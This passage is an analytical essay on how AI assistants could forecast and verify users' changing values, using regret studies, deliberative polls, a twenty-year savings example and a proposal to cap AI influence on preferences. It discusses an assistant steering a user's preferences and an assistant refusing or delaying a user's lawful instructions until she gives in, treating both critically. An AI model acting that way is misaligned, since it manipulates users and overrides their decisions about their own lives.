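She can compare this with the value of remaining childless without knowing what parenthood is like.

Paul objects that someone who bases such a personal decision on statistics about other people is not choosing authentically. For Sarah Moss, the problem is that these statistics may not give a person knowledge about herself, since she can't rule out being an exception, and Moss thinks good decisions should rest on knowledge.

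These objections apply more strongly to how a person decides than to what an assistant can forecast. Parents and patients can report how they value their lives, and those reports can support honest probabilities even when nobody can imagine the experience in advance. A forecast for one person would be correct if she later reported the value it predicted, and probabilities could be checked against many people's reports. But if she decided against parenthood because of a forecast, she would never find out whether it was right.

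### Judging how the change happens

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant can sometimes aim at informed preferences, meaning what users would want if they knew more or had thought harder. This works when preferences change because people learn, but not when values drift, when people deliberately change them, or when an experience transforms them, because the new values may be no better informed than the old ones.

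The Russian could disagree with his younger self about facts or about values. If he wants to keep the land because he wrongly believes that the peasants would have to sell it, correcting the mistake may bring back his old wish. But he and his younger self might agree on every fact and still disagree about how much equality matters, in which case more information would not settle the disagreement.

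Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't think that combining the preferences of earlier and later selves easily settles the disagreement. Besides the problem of how much weight to give each self, this approach treats a person as a collection of moments and ignores the practical unity of her life. They suggest training assistants to follow standards for good assistance rather than to satisfy one set of preferences. A good assistant would admit uncertainty about what the user values and help her make hard choices without claiming to know the best answer. It would also let her values develop through exploration and reflection, without manipulating or restricting them.

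This requires telling legitimate changes from illegitimate ones, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that there is no obvious way to do so. One approach is to ask whether the person knowingly takes part in the change. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness but would like to value frivolity slightly more. If he spends time with his friend Gail, who has the balance he admires, he expects his preferences to move toward hers. Giang understands the cause of the change and wants it to happen, whereas the fox doesn't realise why he has stopped wanting the grapes, and might want them again if he did.

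Deliberate choice can't be a requirement, though. Brenda didn't plan her conversion, and children don't choose the upbringing that forms their first values. A weaker test is whether the change would last once the person learned how it came about. That may work for the fox, but a cult convert may know exactly how she was converted and be grateful. She is judging the process by the values it gave her, so her approval has the same weakness as people's approval of a nudge that has worked on them.

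Asking the earlier self which processes she would accept avoids that weakness, but it may give her too much power. The young Russian might agree to lose his socialism through argument or experience, but not through getting used to comfort. If he rejected every process that could make him a conservative, however, he would be protecting his conclusions from all criticism.

To judge the process, a system would have to forecast why values will change as well as how. Suppose it gives the young man a 70% chance of becoming a conservative. He might become one because he sees collective farms fail, because he enjoys being rich, or because an adviser keeps showing him reasons to hold on to the land. The forecast would get the same score whatever the cause, but the argument for following his new wishes would be very different. Checking a forecast of the cause would require knowing what changed his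 mind, and, as in the kidney-allocation study, his choices alone might not reveal that.

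## What should stand in for ground truth, and how should a system act on it?

When developers can't observe the outcome that a forecast is about, they have to score it against a measurable stand-in. The table compares six.

| Stand-in | How to collect it | Error it carries over | Case where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later answer | Ask the same question at the date the forecast covers | Noise and the system's influence | A user ranks security first the day after a burglary |
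| Later answer, repeated | Ask several times over some weeks and average the answers | The system's influence | She converts to a religion halfway through, and the average describes neither outlook |
| Approval or regret | Ask whether she would make the same choice again | Adaptation and attachment to whatever happened | A woman is glad of the child she had at 14 |
| Experienced well-being | Ask how she feels at random moments, or how satisfied she is with her life | Leaves out what she values apart from feeling good | A man nursing his dying father is miserable but would not be anywhere else |
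| Answer after information and deliberation | Give her a balanced briefing and a discussion, then ask | The choice of information and pressure from the group | She agrees with her group on Sunday and has changed back by spring |
| Reports from people who have made the change | Ask people who already chose the option | Differences between them and her | A shy person relies on people who enjoy working in sales |

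When the forecast is about what someone will say, the natural ground truth is a single later answer. Asking the question several times and averaging the answers is more reliable, since the average of four answers has a quarter of the noise variance of one if the errors are independent. But if the assistant has steered a user toward valuing security, all four answers will reflect that steering.

Most of these measurements also come too late to inform a decision today. A user who is about to commit her savings for twenty years can read a briefing now, but her later answers, regrets and well-being don't exist yet. Someone who made the same commitment twenty years ago can report all three. How much that report helps the user depends on how well it predicts her own experience.

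### Can a stranger's report beat a person's own forecast?

Surrogation means predicting your own reaction from the report of someone who has already had the experience. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert et al., 2009) tested it with speed dates. Thirty-three female students each spent five minutes with one of eight men, and the experiment compared 25 of the women's forecasts with their later ratings, on a scale from 1 to 100. Some women forecast from the man's photograph and profile, and others from the rating another woman had given after meeting him. Each woman then saw the information she had missed, so all of them began the date knowing the same things. Forecasts based on another woman's rating had 49% smaller errors than those based on the photograph and profile.

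In a second experiment, 88 students each wrote a story that a reader would supposedly use to classify their personality. All of them received the same unflattering verdict. Half had forecast their reaction after reading descriptions of the three possible types, and the other half after seeing only how one other student had felt about that verdict. The second group's forecasting errors were 63% smaller.

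Few participants expected this. National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* reports that 75% of the women thought the profile would have given them a better forecast of the date they had just had, and 84% would have preferred the profile for a future date.

These were small studies of feelings that probably lasted minutes, and the people in them reacted to nearly identical events. Reactions to a long commitment may differ much more. Suppose people's reactions to some option have a standard deviation of σ, and a user is a typical member of the group. If she uses the average of n reports as her forecast, her expected squared error is

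$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{1}{n}\right).$$

Suppose her own forecast is 2 points too low on average, with a further random error of 1.5 points. Its expected squared error is 4 + 2.25 = 6.25, so she typically misses by 2.5 points. If σ is 1.5, one stranger's report typically misses by 2.1 points and the average of ten reports by 1.6. If σ is 3, even the average of ten reports typically misses by 3.1 points, so she would do better to use her own forecast.

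People's own forecasts can still be useful alongside other people's reports. The Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?* describes Michael Tyler Mathieu and Samuel Gosling's reanalysis of 11 studies, which found that people were poor at predicting exactly how they would feel but better at predicting whether they would feel worse or better than others in the same situation. An assistant could use other people's reports to set the general level and the user's forecast to adjust it. Suppose patients with some illness rate their happiness at 6.5, while healthy people expect 4.5 on average and the user expects 5.5. The assistant could start from 6.5 and add part of the one-point difference between the two forecasts. The adjustment should be small for forecasts years ahead, because people's forecasts of their life satisfaction added almost no predictive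 power beyond their present ratings.

People tend to discount other people's reports of an experience when predicting how they would feel themselves. Walsh and Ayton (2009), in *My Imagination vs. Your Feelings*, asked 591 people, almost all students, to imagine developing kidney disease and to predict their happiness a year later on a scale from 1 to 9. Some read that ten patients had reported an average of 6.5. Those given only this figure predicted the most happiness, though still less than 6.5. Those given both the figure and a description of the illness predicted less, and those given only the description predicted the least.

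Nobody in the study went on to develop the disease, so Walsh and Ayton used the patients' 6.5 as the correct answer, which assumes that surrogation works. The study is good evidence that people discount reports, but it can't show how many participants were wrong to think they would be less happy than the patients.

Another person's experience can be a poor guide when the two people really do differ, or when the experience has changed since that person had it. In Time's *Your neighbor probably knows better than you do what you will like* (2009), Gilbert says his first wife would be a poor guide to what his second wife would experience because he behaves differently now, though he then suspects himself of the bias he studies.

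### Does a lack of regret show that a choice was right?

The Turnaway Study followed nearly 1,000 American women who had sought an abortion. UCSF's *Five Years After Abortion, Nearly All Women Say It Was the Right Decision* (2020) reports on the 667 who had an abortion at the start of the study and answered up to 11 surveys. Five years later, over 95% said it had been the right decision for them. Secular Pro-Life, a group that opposes abortion, quotes figures from the same project for women who gave birth after clinics turned them away. At the child's first birthday, 7% still wished they could have had the abortion, and after five years 4% did.

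The two groups answered different questions, but nearly all the women in both seem to have accepted what had happened. As with Harman's 14-year-old, a forecast that a woman would approve of the outcome would have been right about 95% of the time, whichever outcome it was. The groups did differ on other measures. *Emotions over five years after denial of abortion in the United States* (Rocca, Moseson and colleagues, 2021) notes that the project found harm to the finances and physical health of women who were turned away.

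Feeling regret is also different from thinking that a decision was wrong. The Guttmacher Institute's *One Week Later, Women Denied an Abortion Feel More Regret* covers women who had an abortion near the clinic's time limit. A week later, 41% reported some regret about it and 90% reported relief, so at least 31% reported both. A developer who counted every report of regret as a failed decision would misread these answers.

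The wording of the question matters too. *Psychological distress does not predict decisional regret in patients undergoing spinal reconstruction* reports two measures of regret for about 110 people who had had surgery. 41% showed no regret on a scale that combines several questions, compared with 63% on a single question. The difference is unsurprising, because one slightly doubtful answer on the longer scale was enough to count as regret.

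The timing of the measurement also matters. *Decision regret of cancer patients after radiotherapy* cites a large study of prostate cancer in which regret became more common over time among men who had radiotherapy and less common among men whose doctors monitored the cancer instead. Comparing the two options by regret could therefore give different results after one year and after five.

Regret among people who have stayed with a choice is even harder to interpret. *The burden of choice* (2026) surveyed 615 doctors about the subspecialty they had chosen, and 9.4% had high regret. The published counts give a share of 15% among doctors under 30 and 4% among those aged 40 or over. The older doctors may have grown used to their work or chosen more carefully, or their unhappiest colleagues may have left. These explanations have very different implications for an assistant advising a young doctor.

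All these studies lack a good estimate of how people would have felt about the other option. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2021) got one by having people toss a coin when they were struggling with a decision, such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship. 80,000 Hours' *Randomised experiment* reports 22,500 tosses, with follow-up surveys after two and six months. For important decisions, people assigned by the toss to make a change were more likely to make it than those assigned to carry on as before. Six months later, they were also happier and more satisfied with their decision.

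Because the instructions were random, this is much better evidence about the two options than the regret of people who chose for themselves. But it comes from people who were undecided enough to toss a coin, and six months may be too short for their values to have adapted to the new job or the single life. The method would also be hard to use for decisions that few people would leave to a coin, such as what to do with their retirement savings.

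### Do opinions formed in deliberation last?

A deliberative poll is an attempt to find out what people would think if they were better informed. Organisers survey a random sample, give some of its members a balanced briefing and a few days of discussion with each other and with experts, and then survey them again.

Lengyel, Göncz and Vépy-Schlemmer (2015), in *Temporary and Lasting Effects of a Deliberative Event*, questioned 90 participants again about a year after a weekend of this kind in Kaposvár, Hungary, and also questioned 96 people who had been interested but had not come. Most of the changes of opinion had been temporary. Changes lasted better in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room*, which followed up more than 500 Americans three months after they had discussed electoral reform online. The table shows the share of the original shift that remained for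 some results from both studies.

| Opinion | Before | Just after | Later | Shift remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay benefits to everyone in need (Hungary) | 53% | 80% | 59% | 22% |
| The government must provide jobs (Hungary) | 38% | 17% | 43% | None |
| Restore voting rights after prison (US) | 50% | 65% | 58% | 53% |
| Oppose partisan challenges to voters (US) | 49% | 72% | 59% | 43% |
| Audit a random sample of ballots (US) | 57% | 64% | 64% | 100% |

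The American figures probably flatter deliberation, because the lab reported proposals on which the change had lasted. They also cover a much shorter period.

*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports a longer follow-up of an earlier American event. In 2019, 523 voters spent a long weekend discussing subjects such as immigration and health care, while a control group of 844 only answered surveys. The researchers combined answers on 26 highly polarised proposals into one score from liberal to conservative. Ten months later, participants' scores had moved most of the way back to where they started, and the effect compared with the control group had disappeared.

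But participants' voting intentions still differed from the control group's. Just before the 2020 election, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to greater political engagement, which the weekend seems to have started. A developer who looked only at policy opinions would have concluded that the event had no lasting effect.

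Fishkin and colleagues argue that deliberation still works as a form of public consultation even if the opinions it produces fade, since its purpose is to record what people think while the arguments are fresh. But if an assistant acts for a user over several years and follows what she said just after deliberating, it will soon be acting on an opinion she no longer expresses.

Whether it should do so depends on why the opinion faded. If she has forgotten the information, her opinion on the Sunday may be the better guide. If she had been going along with her group, her later opinion may be more her own. In Hungary, participants' opinions on benefits had mostly gone back, but they still knew more about matters such as the rules on benefits than they had before the event, so forgetting doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Researchers could brief half of the participants again a year later,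 alone and at home. If those people returned to the opinions they had held on the Sunday, information would be a likelier cause than the group's influence.

These polls measured opinions about policy, so they provide little evidence about whether values formed in deliberation last.

### Does it help to combine several stand-ins?

Since every stand-in has a weakness, one proposal is to use several and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. This works well if their errors are independent, but stand-ins with related errors can agree closely and all be wrong.

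Suppose k stand-ins each have a typical error of σ, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. Then

$$\text{error of their average} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}}, \qquad \text{spread between them} = \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

A later answer, a statement of approval and a rating of well-being might each have a typical error of 2 points. Because all three come from the same person, who has adapted to the outcome, their errors might have a correlation of 0.8. The three measures would then have a typical spread of about 0.9 points, but their average would typically be off by about 1.9. A developer who used the spread to estimate uncertainty would underestimate the typical error by about half. Adding other people's reports or a randomised comparison would help more than asking the same person another question.

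Stand-ins can also disagree because they measure different things. The man nursing his father reports low well-being but no regrets, and both answers are accurate. Averaging them would give a middling score that doesn't describe how he feels or what he values.

The assistant should therefore keep the stand-ins separate and work out which option is best under each. If the same option is best under all of them, their differences don't affect the decision. Otherwise, the assistant should ask the user about the choice. As in any other test, the developer should choose the stand-ins before seeing the results.

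### Should an assistant commit a user's savings for twenty years?

Suppose a woman of 40 asks her assistant to put her savings of $100,000 into a community housing fund. The fund pays a low return and allows no withdrawals for twenty years. Equality matters more to her than security, so the plan suits her now. The assistant also knows of a version that pays slightly less but lets her withdraw her money every five years.

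The table shows how she would rate each option at 60, from 0 to 10, depending on what matters most to her by then.

| Option | Equality still matters most | Security matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty-year commitment | 9 | 2 |
| Renewable five-year terms | 8 | 6 |
| Ordinary savings account | 5 | 7 |

If p is the chance that security comes to matter most, the expected ratings are 9 − 7p for the twenty-year commitment, 8 − 2p for the five-year terms and 5 + 2p for the savings account. The commitment is best if p is below 20%, and the savings account is best if p is above 75%. Between those figures, the five-year terms are best, so the assistant doesn't need a precise forecast.

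The system first checks her present values. She gives the same ranking four times over two months, so her first answer was probably not noise. She still wants the plan after reading about the costs of unemployment and long-term care, so she doesn't seem to have overlooked those risks. Neither result shows what she will want at 60. She puts the chance of changing her priorities at 5%, which would favour the twenty-year commitment.

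The assistant then looks at people who joined the fund at about her age twenty years ago. Among them, 35% now put security first, but only 12% regret joining. Either figure could serve as the chance that the commitment will turn out badly for her, and they lead to different choices:

| Chance used for p | Twenty-year commitment | Five-year terms |
|---|---|---|
| 12% (regret) | 8.16 | 7.76 |
| 35% (present ranking) | 6.55 | 7.30 |

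If the assistant recommends the five-year terms and 12% is right, she loses 0.40 points. If it recommends the commitment and 35% is right, she loses 0.75. Unless the assistant has good reason to trust the regret figure more, the five-year terms are the safer recommendation. One reason to trust it less is that people tend to come to terms with decisions they can't reverse. But the earlier members lived through a different twenty years, and she may know things the assistant doesn't, for example that she will inherit a house.

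These calculations count only how she would rate the result at 60. She might reply that, like Parfit's young Russian, she wants the long commitment because she is afraid of becoming more cautious. The 35% would then be a reason to lock the money away. More data about former members wouldn't settle whether the assistant should serve her present wishes or the ones she will have at 60.

### What should a forecast allow a system to do?

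The assistant in this example can be right about her future values without having the authority to act on them. Developers can build in that distinction by letting the forecasting part of the system raise a question or suggest an alternative, but requiring the user's permission to move money. Separating forecasts from actions also makes the forecasts easier to test. If the assistant records some forecasts without acting on them or showing them to anyone, those forecasts can't cause the outcomes they predict.

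The assistant should give its forecast as a range. "Between 12% and 35% of people like you" is more useful to her than "23%", because the twenty-year commitment is her best option at one end of the range but not at the other. For numerical forecasts, developers can check whether ranges meant to contain 80% of later answers do so.

Asking again at intervals limits how long the assistant can act on an outdated answer. If 35% of people change their priorities over twenty years at a steady rate, about 10% of those who haven't yet changed will do so in any five-year period. But, as with repeated interviews about treatment wishes, each check can produce a false alarm. Suppose noise alone makes 8% of people appear to switch at each check. Over three checks, 22% of users whose values never changed would appear to have switched at least once. If the assistant asks again two weeks after an apparent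 switch and acts only if both answers differ from the original, the figure falls to about 2%, assuming that the errors are independent. The real improvement would be smaller, since people who are close to undecided will waver repeatedly.

When the forecast is uncertain, a reversible option is often worth a small sacrifice, as the five-year terms are here. But keeping options open can also make people less happy with what they chose. In an experiment that Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert published in 2002, students who could still exchange a photograph they had chosen to keep liked it less than students who couldn't. Some decisions, such as whether to have a child, have no reversible version.

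Finally, users should be able to see what the assistant expects them to want, and why, and to tell it to stop using the forecast. A user's rejection should change how the assistant behaves, but developers shouldn't treat it as proof that the forecast was wrong, since most of the women in the speed-dating study would have rejected the more accurate method. Showing someone a forecast may also influence her. For instance, she may read that people like her become cautious and begin to think of herself that way. Developers could measure this effect with another randomised comparison.

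### Constructive alignment

Kanwal and Tran combine several of these ideas in their 2026 proposal, which they call constructive alignment. They start from the assumption that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, and ask how to govern that influence. In their framework, a system tries to improve a person's well-being over a whole course of events. Since it can only estimate well-being, it must also obey five constraints:

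- it should not increase conflict between someone's short-term wants and deeper commitments;
- the person should endorse the course of events when looking back at the end;
- the system's influence on preferences should stay within limits;
- it should not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate;
- the less certain it is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

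The last constraint would favour the five-year terms in the savings example. The requirement of later endorsement has the same weakness as the regret studies, since people may endorse whatever happened to them. The limit on influence reduces this problem, because it restricts how far a system could reshape someone until she approved. Kanwal and Tran define influence by comparison with a baseline:

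$$\Delta_t = d\big(E_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,E_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max}, \qquad \sum_t \Delta_t \le B.$$

Here θ<sub>t</sub> is the person's preferences at time t, π is the system's behavior, π<sub>0</sub> is the baseline, and d measures the distance between the expected preferences under π and π<sub>0</sub>. This distance may never exceed δ<sub>max</sub>, and its total over time may not exceed a budget B. If an assistant keeps a user's rating of security half a point away from where it would otherwise be at each of 20 yearly checks, the total is 10. A budget of 5 would rule this out, even though the distance is small each year. The rule would also detect an assistant that keeps someone's preferences from changing as they otherwise would, which a comparison with her own earlier answers would not.

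Kanwal and Tran intend δ<sub>max</sub> to limit how fast preferences shift, but their formula caps the size of the gap at any moment, so a system could use the whole allowance in one day. The formula also compares expected preferences. If a system were equally likely to push a user toward either extreme, the gap could be zero even though the system was certain to change her preferences.

The baseline is a bigger difficulty. Trials that randomly withhold the system could estimate it for groups, but developers would still have to decide what to compare the system with. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor may be the right comparison for an educational system. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where someone's existing path involves addiction or discrimination.

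The proposal has not become a working system. Kanwal and Tran leave three research questions open: how to measure preferences, what the limits should be and how to estimate factual error. They make a similar criticism of full-stack alignment, another recent approach, which tries to keep values consistent from individual users up to companies and institutions. They think it describes what consistency should look like without providing a way to train or control a system to achieve it. The standards of good assistance that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour would be easier to start using, because an assistant can admit uncertainty and offer alternatives without first measuring a baseline.

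### Are these safeguards worth having?

One objection is that following up former members of a fund for twenty years is expensive, and users will soon tire of an assistant that keeps asking about their values. Kanwal and Tran answer that requirements should increase with a system's influence. A music app that misjudges someone's taste wastes a few minutes, so it can just respond to what she skips. An assistant that manages her savings should meet a higher standard. It can also limit its questions to those whose answers could change what it does. In the savings example, new evidence that moved p from 35% to 50% would not change the assistant's action, so it would have no reason to bother her.

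People may also object that an assistant shouldn't question an adult's choices based on what strangers did. The objection is strong if the assistant refuses to carry out her instructions, or delays them until she gives in. It is weaker if the assistant gives its forecast once, mentions the five-year terms and then does what she decides. Even then, listing the five-year terms first or calling the other plan a "lock-in" might change her choice without giving her any new information. Developers can test for this by varying the order and wording, but they still have to choose some order.

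Giving the present user the final say has the opposite risk, because the woman at 60 has no say in what she signs at 40. An assistant that always defers to her will treat her present values as permanent whenever she does. Renewable terms partly address this, since she can decide again at 45, 50 and 55. If she insists on the twenty-year commitment, the assistant can suggest committing only half of the money. If she refuses that too, it has to choose between respecting her decision and protecting her later self, who can't yet object. For a legal use of her own money, respecting her decision seems right, partly because the forecast that she will regret it is so uncertain. The case for deferring would be weaker if nearly everyone who had made the same commitment had ended up in poverty.
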